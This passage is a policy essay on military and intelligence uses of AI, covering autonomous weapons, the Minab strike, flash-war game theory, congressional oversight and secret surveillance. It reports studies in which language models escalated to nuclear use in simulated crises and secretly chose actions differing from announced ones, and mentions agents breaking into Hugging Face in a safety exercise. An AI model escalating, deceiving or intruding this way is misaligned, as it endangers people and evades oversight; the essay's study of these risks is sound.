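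The gap becomes more serious when the two technologies are used together. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* describes a hearing on 19 May at which Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". The Pentagon had also asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year. An officer may soon receive a target from one machine and assign it to another. Each machine could meet its own technical standard without anyone examining the officer's role.

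Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told Ernst that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing the lessons of Iran as one reason. His examples were all weapons, such as machines that hunt for mines and interceptors in space that would have 90 seconds to stop a missile. An update along these lines might let weapons act more freely without covering recommendation software.

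In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called for the definitions to be updated. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has revised the directive since then. One useful change would be to apply the directive's testing and training requirements to any software that puts a building on a strike list. The tests would include checking whether reviewers notice planted errors.

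### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Meanwhile the Pentagon is reorganising to use many more autonomous weapons. In April, Hegseth told a House committee that the military would soon have a "sub-unified command" for them (Common Dreams, *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*). On 30 September he announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Two weeks later he said each armed service would also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

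Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December on a memo dated 30 November. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says that without legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

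According to the memo, the command's mission is to quickly build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. This makes military sense, because an army that fires a million-dollar missile at every thousand-dollar drone will run out of missiles first. The mission statement that Vincent quotes does not mention human judgment. The omission may mean little, since the memo is one page long and mostly about deadlines, and Directive 3000.09 would apply to the command's weapons anyway. But the department would be expanding its autonomous forces under a directive that its research chief considers out of date.

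### What would the missing records show?

People approved both the launch that killed the Tornado's crew and the strike on the school, but they relied on wrong information. The Patriot crew had almost no time to check it. At Minab, satellite pictures had shown the correct information for years, but the record that officers used did not include it. A second officer reading the same record would probably have approved the strike too, so a second approval would have helped only if it drew on separate information, such as a recent photograph.

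The records needed to answer the remaining questions may already exist. Maven's logs could show whether a warning about old data appeared, who saw it and how long they spent on the file before approving the target. For the campaign as a whole, the Pentagon could report how many of the first 1,000 targets the software had suggested, how many of its suggestions officers rejected, and how many strikes hit the wrong place. It could publish these totals without revealing where any target was. Until it does, there is little evidence for either the claim that Maven preserves careful judgment or the claim that it has destroyed it.

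The Pentagon has released very little so far about the Minab strike. An independent investigation reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and an official said the delay since then came from the need to examine failures that went back years. By July, the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit (Associated Press, 2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to wait until after the elections to release the findings. Officials said the investigation had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon described it as ongoing. A House bill would require the final report within 30 days of its completion, but the Pentagon would decide when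 it is complete.

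## Why would rival states hand decisions to machines they do not fully trust?

A navy may know that its targeting software makes mistakes and still let it fire without an officer's approval, because waiting for approval could mean losing to a faster enemy. Suppose our navy and a rival's patrol the same strait. Each can require human approval for every shot or leave the decision to software. The table shows the value of each outcome, first to us and then to the rival.

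| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We keep human approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| We delegate | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Whatever its rival does, each navy does better by delegating, so both delegate and get a payoff of 2, when they could have had 3 if neither had delegated. A navy will delegate even to software it does not fully trust, as long as it believes that being slow is worse than sometimes being wrong.

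Now suppose two automated fleets are likely to start a war by accident, so each navy gets 0 if both delegate. If our rival delegates, we now do better to hold back, because we get 1 instead of 0. But we still do better to delegate if our rival holds back, so each navy wants to be the only one that delegates. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

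A driver can win a game of chicken by throwing away the steering wheel where the other driver can see it. A government could similarly announce that its weapons will respond automatically. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. If both governments try this at once, they get the equivalent of a crash, the worst outcome in the game.

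### Which game are they playing?

The answer depends partly on how likely accidents are. Suppose an accidental war would cost each side 20. If both delegate and the chance of such a war is *p*, each gets

2 − 20p

Holding back against a rival that delegates is worth 1, so it is the better reply when *p* is above 5%. At 10%, both delegating is worth 0, as in the second game. Against such a rival, an admiral who puts the chance at 3% would therefore delegate, while one with identical weapons who puts it at 8% would hold back. Neither has much evidence, because automated fleets have never fought each other and each navy keeps its software secret.

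A single automated fleet might also start a war by mistake. If both governments believed the chance was 6% when one navy delegates and 12% when both do, each would do better to hold back, whatever the other did. Against a rival that holds back, for example, delegating would be worth 2.8, compared with 3 for holding back.

A few seconds also matter more in some tasks than in others. A ship with a missile thirty seconds away may not survive a ten-second wait for approval, while a staff that has spent months planning an invasion loses nothing by waiting ten hours. Governments are therefore most likely to delegate missile and computer network defence, and have much less reason to delegate the decision to start a war.

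It also matters whether each side can see what the other has done. Two navies in a prisoner's dilemma might both keep requiring human approval if they met every week and each could spot cheating and respond. But human approval can be a software setting, and a ship looks the same from a satellite whether the setting is on or off. Lying is generally easier when a technology provides little evidence of planned wrongdoing, according to an article in Lawfare.

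Secrecy causes a different problem in a game of chicken. A navy that delegates in secret does not frighten its rival into holding back. With the numbers above, a navy does better to delegate whenever it thinks the chance that its rival has delegated is below 50%. If each navy wrongly believes the other is holding back, both will delegate.

### How could machines escalate a conflict that nobody chose?

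In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Michael Horowitz and CNAS's Paul Scharre warn that the limits of machine learning could make inadvertent conflict more likely. Scharre has called the fastest version of such a conflict a "flash war".

Software tends to work best in conditions like those its makers trained and tested it in. A navy can test its system against a simulated enemy, but not against the enemy's real software. Two systems that behave sensibly in their own tests may therefore react to each other in ways neither navy expected.

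In the strait, for example, one of our drones might lose its satellite signal and drift towards a rival ship. The ship's software jams the drone. Our software treats jamming as a likely sign of attack, so it fires at the jammer, and the rival's software fires back. If each step takes two seconds and an officer needs thirty seconds to understand the first alarm, the fleets can go through fifteen steps before she can make a decision. A battle can start this way even though every system followed its instructions and neither government wanted one.

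No war is known to have started this way. The usual evidence is an analogy with financial markets, where companies have let their programs trade with one another at high speed.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling about $4.1 billion worth of E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of American shares. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. Combined with the clock times in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, its account gives roughly this sequence:

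| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, buy many of the contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | These traders sell aggressively. Volume rises, so the program sells faster. |
| 2:44 to 2:45:28 | The traders pass contracts back and forth among themselves, because few other people are buying. |
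| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| After the pause | Buyers return and prices start to recover. The program keeps selling until 2:51. |

The program created feedback because it was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 900. If traders then passed the same contracts among themselves until volume reached 30,000, the target rose to 2,700, even though nobody new wanted to buy. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to shed contracts sold about 80,000, while those who wanted to keep them bought only about 50,000.

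The pause worked because it held the price still for five seconds, during which some other traders decided to buy. Nobody had found or fixed the program that set off the crash, and it kept selling by the same rule while prices rose. Slides published by the SEC (2010), the American stock-market regulator, also date the start of the rebound to the pause.

However, the pause covered only one market, and at about the same time a second crisis was starting in individual shares, which trade elsewhere. In response, the SEC approved a rule in June that would make every American exchange stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well, but that it might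 be too short if real news had caused the fall. A war would produce plenty of real news, such as a ship in the strait that might still be burning after a five-second pause in the shooting.

The exchange could impose its pause because every E-Mini order went through its computers. It stopped all the traders at once, under rules they had already accepted, so none lost ground to the others by stopping. No equivalent body controls two navies at war. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it has to meet first, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decision. A navy that paused by itself would give its enemy a five-second advantage, and missiles already in flight would keep going. The navies could agree before a war to build automatic pauses into their software, but each would have to trust that the other had done so.

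### What do language models do in simulated crises?

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight simulated countries at once, starting from a peaceful situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

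Payne, who teaches at King's College London, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose what they would really do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

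| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. It rarely used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly.

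The 14% includes one deliberate all-out war, by Gemini, and two by GPT-5.2 that resulted from simulated accidents. Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, to represent a technical failure or a misunderstood order. In one game, GPT-5.2 had chosen a large nuclear attack that it described as "strictly limited", and the accident turned this into total war. Its opponent would have seen the attack but could not have known that part of it was an accident.

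### What can a simulated leader show about a real one?

A language model has no family in the threatened city, and it cannot lose an election or go to prison. In Payne's games, it won by gaining territory or knocking out the other side. Real leaders have gone through serious crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons. A model may also respond as if the game were fiction, where nuclear crises often end badly because that makes a better story.

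Humans playing war games don't face real consequences either, so comparing them with models is fairer. Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But the models were very sensitive to how the researchers described the crisis, and different instructions might make them calmer. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple changes of this kind substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's game.

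Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate how often a model would start a war. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. His deadlines were counted in turns, which is different from having only seconds to think.

The games are more useful as a warning about testing. A ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have concluded that it was too timid, and could have been badly surprised when time ran short. Governments are much more likely to use a model as an adviser than as a president. A model that gave more aggressive advice near a deadline would do so when officials had the least time to question it.

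### How much time is there in a nuclear crisis?

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than fifteen minutes. Suppose it takes eight minutes to detect and confirm an attack, four to brief the president, and five to send an order and launch before the enemy's missiles arrive. The president then has thirteen minutes to decide if the warning comes thirty minutes ahead, and no time if it comes fifteen minutes ahead. A government with so little warning might be tempted to let a machine decide, even though a mistake could kill millions of people.

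Early on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because the satellite system was new, ground radar had not confirmed the attack, and he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was right, as sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

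Petrov may not have prevented a war on his own, because he could not launch anything and his superiors might also have had doubts. A machine that required confirmation from radar might also have classified the alarm as false. But Petrov also considered whether the reported attack made sense as an American plan, which the satellite system could not do. Unlike the officers who approved the strike on Minab, he had information that did not come from the system he was checking.

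In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In principle, this ruled out handing the most alarming decision to machines. But they did not say how much time a leader should have to decide, or how much of the evidence could come from AI, so a president's approval could still be a formality.

### What have the United States and China agreed since?

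In September 2026 the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House expected the next exchange by November.

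On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

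The planned US-China channel for AI incidents may mainly handle accidents with civilian AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

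Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

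Bessent's version would not prevent a flash war even if both governments kept to it. An admiral could send a fleet into the strait after careful thought, and the fleet's software could then escalate an encounter with a drone into a battle.

Trump and Xi also met President Putin in Shenzhen, and the three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps to manage those risks or limit nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It is unclear whether the separate exchange on AI due in November took place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

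A telephone call cannot do what the exchange's computers did in 2010, because the first shots would be over before anyone answered, but it might still prevent more. In Payne's simulation, only the player who had an accident knew that it was one. A real government could call its rival and explain, though the rival would have to decide whether to believe it. That decision may be easier for officials who already know one another, which supports the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) for talking regularly before the first emergency.

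### Could AI give leaders more time?

Faster analysis can leave more time for a single urgent decision, including a nuclear one. If AI cut the time to detect and confirm an attack from eight minutes to three, the president with a fifteen-minute warning would have three minutes to decide instead of none. AI might also have recognised that sunlight caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm. Intelligence analysis could help even more if it revealed preparations for an attack days in advance. But these gains depend on reliable warnings.

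A government also has more time if it doesn't need to launch before the enemy's missiles land. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in the Texas National Security Review, argues that countries confident they could retaliate after an attack have less reason to take risks with AI. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning was real.

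In the 1980s the Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation. If nuclear explosions had cut contact with Moscow, a system called Perimeter would have let a small crew in a bunker order a retaliatory strike. Leaders who trusted the system had less need to act on an uncertain warning. Soviet leaders also considered a fully automatic version but rejected it.

Commanders have their own reasons to keep people involved in decisions. A captain whose software sinks a passenger ferry may face a court martial, while the software's designers do not. A general who hands decisions to a machine gives up some of his own authority. A dictator who already worries about disloyal officers may worry even more about weapons that a hacker could set off. Delegation worth 4 to a country may therefore be worth only 2 to the person who has to authorise it.

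The reasons for requiring human approval are strongest in peacetime. A captain who insists on approving every shot during an exercise may change her mind when thirty missiles are coming towards her ship and she can only assess three of them. If captains on both sides wait until then to turn off human approval, their automated systems will interact for the first time during a battle.

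## Can legislatures, courts and inspectors keep up with AI in war and intelligence?

If two automated fleets start a battle that neither government chose, it might last ten minutes, but American law gives the president 48 hours to report it to Congress. In a lot of outside supervision, armies and intelligence agencies likewise act first and explain themselves later, often in secret, to a few people with security clearances. This can work if somebody inside the agency can explain the action in time to stop the next one.

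### How do outsiders supervise secret work?

According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, the US president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees fully informed about intelligence activities but does not need their approval. Congress can still refuse to fund an activity.

Judges supervise some surveillance. Under the U.S. Code, the chief justice picks 11 federal judges for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's requests in secret, usually without an opposing lawyer. Inside the agencies, lawyers review operations, and inspectors general investigate waste and lawbreaking and report to both Congress and the agency's head. If they all miss something or keep quiet about it, an employee might tell a journalist.

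A president can weaken these checks without abolishing them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The Pentagon inspector general's office still published its critical report on civilian-harm staff in 2026.

Britain brings judges in earlier but gives its legislature less legal power. A minister's warrant to intercept someone's messages normally needs a senior judge's approval before the interception begins. In an urgent case the interception can start at once, but the judge must decide within three working days. But no law requires Parliament to approve a war. In April 2018 Theresa May's government joined air strikes on Syria before the House of Commons had debated them.

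### How much could AI finish before a legal deadline?

Three American laws set deadlines for telling outsiders about military force, covert action and surveillance. Congress wrote them with human planners in mind.

**Military force.** The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending American forces into hostilities. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirement* (2023), the report must explain why the forces were sent, under what authority, and how long the fighting may last. The president then has 60 days from when the report arrives or was due to stop using those forces, unless Congress approves, and can claim up to 30 more days to withdraw them safely. A 2023 addition requires a report within 48 hours of almost any attack involving American forces. The report must include the number of casualties, but it need not state whether software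 chose the targets.

**Covert action** is an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires a "finding", in which the president states that the action is necessary and important to national security. The finding must be in writing, but if there is no time to write one, an official must record the president's decision as it is made and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise something that has already happened. The intelligence committees should normally receive the finding before the operation starts.

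In an emergency, the U.S. attorney general can order electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence without waiting for the special court's approval. The U.S. Code requires the attorney general to inform a judge at the time and apply for approval within seven days. If the judge refuses, the government generally may not use what it collected.

Suppose a president wants to shut down a rival's 40 oil ports by hacking their control systems. A human team needs 30 days per port, and an AI system needs six hours. As part of the same operation, the attorney general orders emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, and investigators record 300 phone calls. An analyst can study 40 calls in a week, while the AI can study all 300 in an afternoon.

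| Time limit | What must happen by then | What people finish | What the AI finishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 hours | A written finding, or a report to Congress on hostilities | No ports | 8 ports |
| 7 days | An application to the surveillance court | 40 calls | 300 calls |
| 60 days | An end to hostilities, unless Congress approves them | 2 ports | 40 ports, by the tenth day |

Congress could stop the human team after two ports and save the other 38, but the AI would finish all 40 before Congress could act. Similarly, by the time the judge refuses the application, the AI may have used the calls to suggest 50 other people to investigate, and deleting the recordings will not make investigators forget those names.

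The rule on covert action is the best suited to fast operations, because it requires notice before the operation. But the president can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders, or delay it and explain why later. A single finding could also cover all 40 ports. The president must report any significant change to the operation, but if the AI changes its own plan at the 23rd port, someone has to notice the change before the president can report it. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that the rules also cover cyber capabilities used in a covert action.

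Automation might also prevent the 60-day clock from starting. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) explains that presidents have long read part of the law as covering situations with a "serious risk from hostile fire" to American forces. The Obama administration argued that its limited, low-risk air operations in Libya did not count as hostilities. A future president could make the same argument about an attack by hackers or drones with no Americans in range. This check therefore weakens as American forces face less danger, even if the attack does great damage.

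### Did the Iran campaign test the 60-day limit?

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and Trump notified Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the deadline. Most of the bombing was over by then, because a ceasefire had started on 7 April, 38 days into the war. On 1 May Trump told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated".

Anderson finds this hard to accept. American ships were still blockading Iran's ports, and on 19 April US forces had fired on a ship to disable its engine. The law also applies when fighting is imminent, and Trump kept threatening to resume it. Earlier presidents had avoided the deadline by treating separate air strikes as separate conflicts, which Brian Finucane, a legal commentator, calls "salami slicing". Trump extended the argument to a pause in a single war.

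Fighting resumed on 7 July. The administration treated its new notice to Congress as the start of another 60-day period (Zengerle, 2026, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*). *The War Clock Never Stopped*, from the watchdog group POGO, argues that the 60-day clock never reset because the hostilities had never durably ended. Even by the administration's count, the second period ran out in early September. In November, American forces struck Iran's Qeshm Island in what Washington called a defensive operation (Weiss, 2026, *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump’s authority to launch further Iran strikes*).

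On 23 June the Senate voted 50–48 for a resolution, already passed by the House, directing Trump to end the hostilities with Iran. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reports that the two chambers had never before both passed such a resolution under the 1973 war powers law. The White House replied that the resolution had no legal force because it did not go to the president for signature. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling supports that view, though the courts have not settled the question for war powers. Trump ignored the resolution, according to Murray in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*, and a similar one failed 48–51 in November.

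An Iranian-American group sued Trump over the Iran war in September. Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* explains that courts usually dismiss such cases because they see them as political disputes or because the plaintiffs cannot show that the government's action injured them. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects them to fall well short of the votes needed to override a veto.

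So the campaign did test the limit, and the limit failed to end the war. Members of Congress knew about the war from the start and had 115 days to discuss it before the June vote, but they were divided, the president disputed their authority, and no court stepped in. AI was not the main reason the limit failed, and faster oversight would not have solved any of these problems.

AI could make it easier for a president to wage war without Congress's approval. JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026) warns that a president could alternate short bursts of force with ceasefires and never need that approval. If AI lets an army do in two days what used to take two months, each burst can achieve much more before Congress has scheduled a vote.

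The law has had some effect, though. Anderson points out that Trump, like earlier presidents, adjusted the pace and scope of operations so he could claim to comply. A president who needs Congress to pay for a war has a reason to avoid openly breaking its rules.

### The double black box

Although Congress knew that the country was at war with Iran, it may not know that an agency is using AI. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that secret agencies using opaque AI create two obstacles to supervision. Secrecy prevents most people from examining the decision, and the few who get access may be unable to find out how the AI reached its result.

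Secrecy and the opacity of AI models each make the other harder to overcome. An inspector with a security clearance can ask an analyst why she put a man on a watch list. Researchers outside government can test a commercial model that nobody fully understands. But if a secret agency uses an opaque model to choose the names, the inspector may find nobody who can explain the choice, and the researchers have no access to the model to test it.

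In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) describes the problems Deeks expects particular overseers to face. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data that trained a system, especially if a contractor did the training. Legislators may not know how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed, or whether officials used AI to write an important intelligence report. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate, and they may be reluctant to ask because both parties tend to see AI as essential to competing with China.

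Deeks would extend the reporting rules for war and covert action to high-risk AI. Patel, who works on national security law at the Brennan Center, supports more reporting but doubts that these rules suit AI. They are designed for separate actions that somebody can identify and report, but an AI system supporting a battlefield headquarters may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. Congress would have to specify which of those decisions it wanted reported.

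### How have overseers found things out before?

In 1986 President Reagan secretly authorised missile transfers to Iran. Several months later, with the operation already under way, an intelligence committee and the head of the CIA signed an agreement on advance notice of certain arms deliveries (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The committee should have known about the Iran operation but did not. A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales that November. In 1987 Reagan required findings, the president's authorisations of covert action, to be in writing and banned retroactive ones. Congress put both rules into law in 1991.

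In 2013 Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, leaked a secret court order that required a phone company to hand over millions of Americans' call records. The surveillance court had approved the programme, and the intelligence committees knew about it. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. It also required the government to consider releasing the court's most important opinions, and Patel says the public has learned from these how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules.

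These cases suggest that overseers can overcome secrecy, although it took a press report in the first case and a leak in the second. Neither involved modern AI, so they provide little evidence about whether the opacity of models hinders oversight. The Minab school strike is a better test of that. Pentagon investigators reportedly concluded that staff had relied too heavily on Maven and used old information. They could discover this without knowing how a neural network works, because the mistakes were in a database and in people's habits.

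Deeks's argument is therefore strongest when the model's own judgment is the problem. If a model marks a man as dangerous because of a combination of 5,000 weak signals, there may be no out-of-date label to find. An inspector could still test the model on thousands of people whose histories are known to measure how often it is wrong, but the test might not explain why the model marked this man, which is what he wants to know.

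### What changes when an agency can read everything?

East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and also used informers. At that ratio the United States would need nearly two million employees. Few democracies would pay for that, so most people's lives stayed private even where the law let an agency examine them.

The shortage of staff also imposed some discipline. An agency that can study only a thousand people has to choose which ones, and its officers usually have to give reasons. If the agency can use a model to study everyone, it can collect data first and look for suspects afterwards, without having to justify starting with a particular person.

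Wider surveillance does not necessarily produce better intelligence. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are planning an attack, and a model correctly classifies 99% of the plotters and 99% of everyone else. It finds 990 plotters but also flags about a million innocent people, so fewer than one in 1,000 people on its list are plotters. Checking each name for twenty minutes would take more than 330,000 hours, so the agency will be tempted to act on the list without checking it.

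The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much better on data collection than on what AI does with the data. Patel reports that one programme, which needs no court order for each target, targeted nearly 300,000 people abroad in 2024 and also collected their communications with Americans. She mentions social media monitoring and facial recognition by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security as uses of AI that directly affect Americans' rights. None of this shows that an agency has used AI to profile the whole population. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance shows that both sides took the possibility seriously, but it is not evidence that such a programme exists.

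### Could an AI assessment reach a leader before anyone can object?

In an October 2002 report, American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and the report included its dissent. The war went ahead, but the dissent gave any official who read it a reason to doubt the main conclusion and made it harder to claim afterwards that everyone had agreed.

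Suppose a president puts the same question to an AI system with access to all the raw intelligence. She gets an answer in two minutes and orders a strike an hour later. The State Department's analysts would have disagreed, but they had no draft to dissent from and may not have known that she asked.

She should probably ask the AI for the best case against its own answer, but the same model would be working from the same reports and might repeat its mistake. She could also send the answer to the analysts and wait a day, but AI makes it much easier to skip them because she no longer needs them to write the assessment.

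So far this is a prediction about presidents, not a documented case. Cases would also be hard to document if Deeks is right that Congress may not know when officials have used AI to produce an intelligence report.

### Who is left to tell anyone?

Replacing staff with software leaves fewer people who might witness and report abuse, as in the targeting cell that shrank from more than 2,000 people to 20. If each person independently had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting a serious abuse, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 86% with 2,000 people and about 2% with 20. These figures are only a rough guide, because colleagues influence one another.

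When AI replaces staff, investigators also lose what people write down in their ordinary work, such as a lawyer's email advising against an operation or a request to see the order in writing. At Minab, an analyst's note was one of the few signs that anyone had noticed the changes at the site. If one model does both the analyst's and the lawyer's jobs, there may be no disagreement on record for an inspector to find.

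In an *Indian Express* column about a researcher who left Anthropic with a public warning, Sharma and Monalisa argue that people should not have to depend on employees speaking out. Their argument is about AI companies, but it applies at least as well to secret agencies, where a leaker may go to prison. Leaks are also selective and can expose legitimate operations. Giving overseers reliable access to the records would be better.

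### Can logs replace witnesses?

Software can keep much fuller records than people, who forget details and sometimes lie about them. A log could show every question an official asked, the documents and model version used to answer it, what the official saw and how long she spent on it.

The Iran arms scandal shows how useful such records can be. Two of the White House officials involved, Oliver North and John Poindexter, deleted thousands of their emails, but investigators recovered copies from the system's backup tapes, which the two men had not managed to erase.

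Someone outside the office that runs an operation needs to hold the log of its AI decisions. An inspector general could receive a copy automatically as the system works, and the agency should not be able to edit or delete that copy. The intelligence committees also need the right to see it without asking the officials it might embarrass. Anthropic, for example, cannot see the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitoring tool, so the scores do not help the company notice misuse.

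Existing law may not give the congressional intelligence committees access to every log. The U.S. Code lets them request material about covert actions that is in the government's "possession, custody, or control". If only a contractor holds the logs, the agency might argue that it has nothing to hand over, although a committee could try to subpoena the contractor.

To interpret the logs, whoever receives them needs security clearances, technical staff, and a preserved copy of the model for rerunning disputed decisions. The model's own explanation is not enough, because it may not describe what produced the answer. Inspectors could not read every entry from a busy system, so they would need software to search the logs, preferably from a supplier other than the system's. They would also need to know what to search for, and they often learn this from whistleblowers.

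## Could concentrated control of AI be safer than dispersed control?

A single AI project would be easier to inspect than several. The stronger arguments for keeping the most capable AI in few hands concern the risks from terrorists, careless competitors and hostile dictatorships. Someone could take the danger of tyranny seriously and still think a monopoly is safer.

### What if anyone could destroy a city?

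In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, instead of needing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom calls people who would do such things even if it greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual".

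Punishment does not deter these people, and reducing their number helps little. Bostrom suggests that halving it might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If one attacker could kill billions, having five hundred potential attackers instead of a thousand hardly matters. He concludes that protection against a wide range of black balls would require policing good enough to stop almost every attempt, and a global authority able to overrule states. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

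A strategic AI could be dangerous in the same way if it made such weapons easy to design. Suppose everyone who controls one has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, whether through malice or carelessness. With *n* independent holders, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is

1 − 0.99^(10n)

That is about 10% for one holder and 87% for twenty. But holders differ. If nineteen of the twenty are careful, with a 0.1% chance each, and one is reckless, with an 18% chance, the average is still about 1%.

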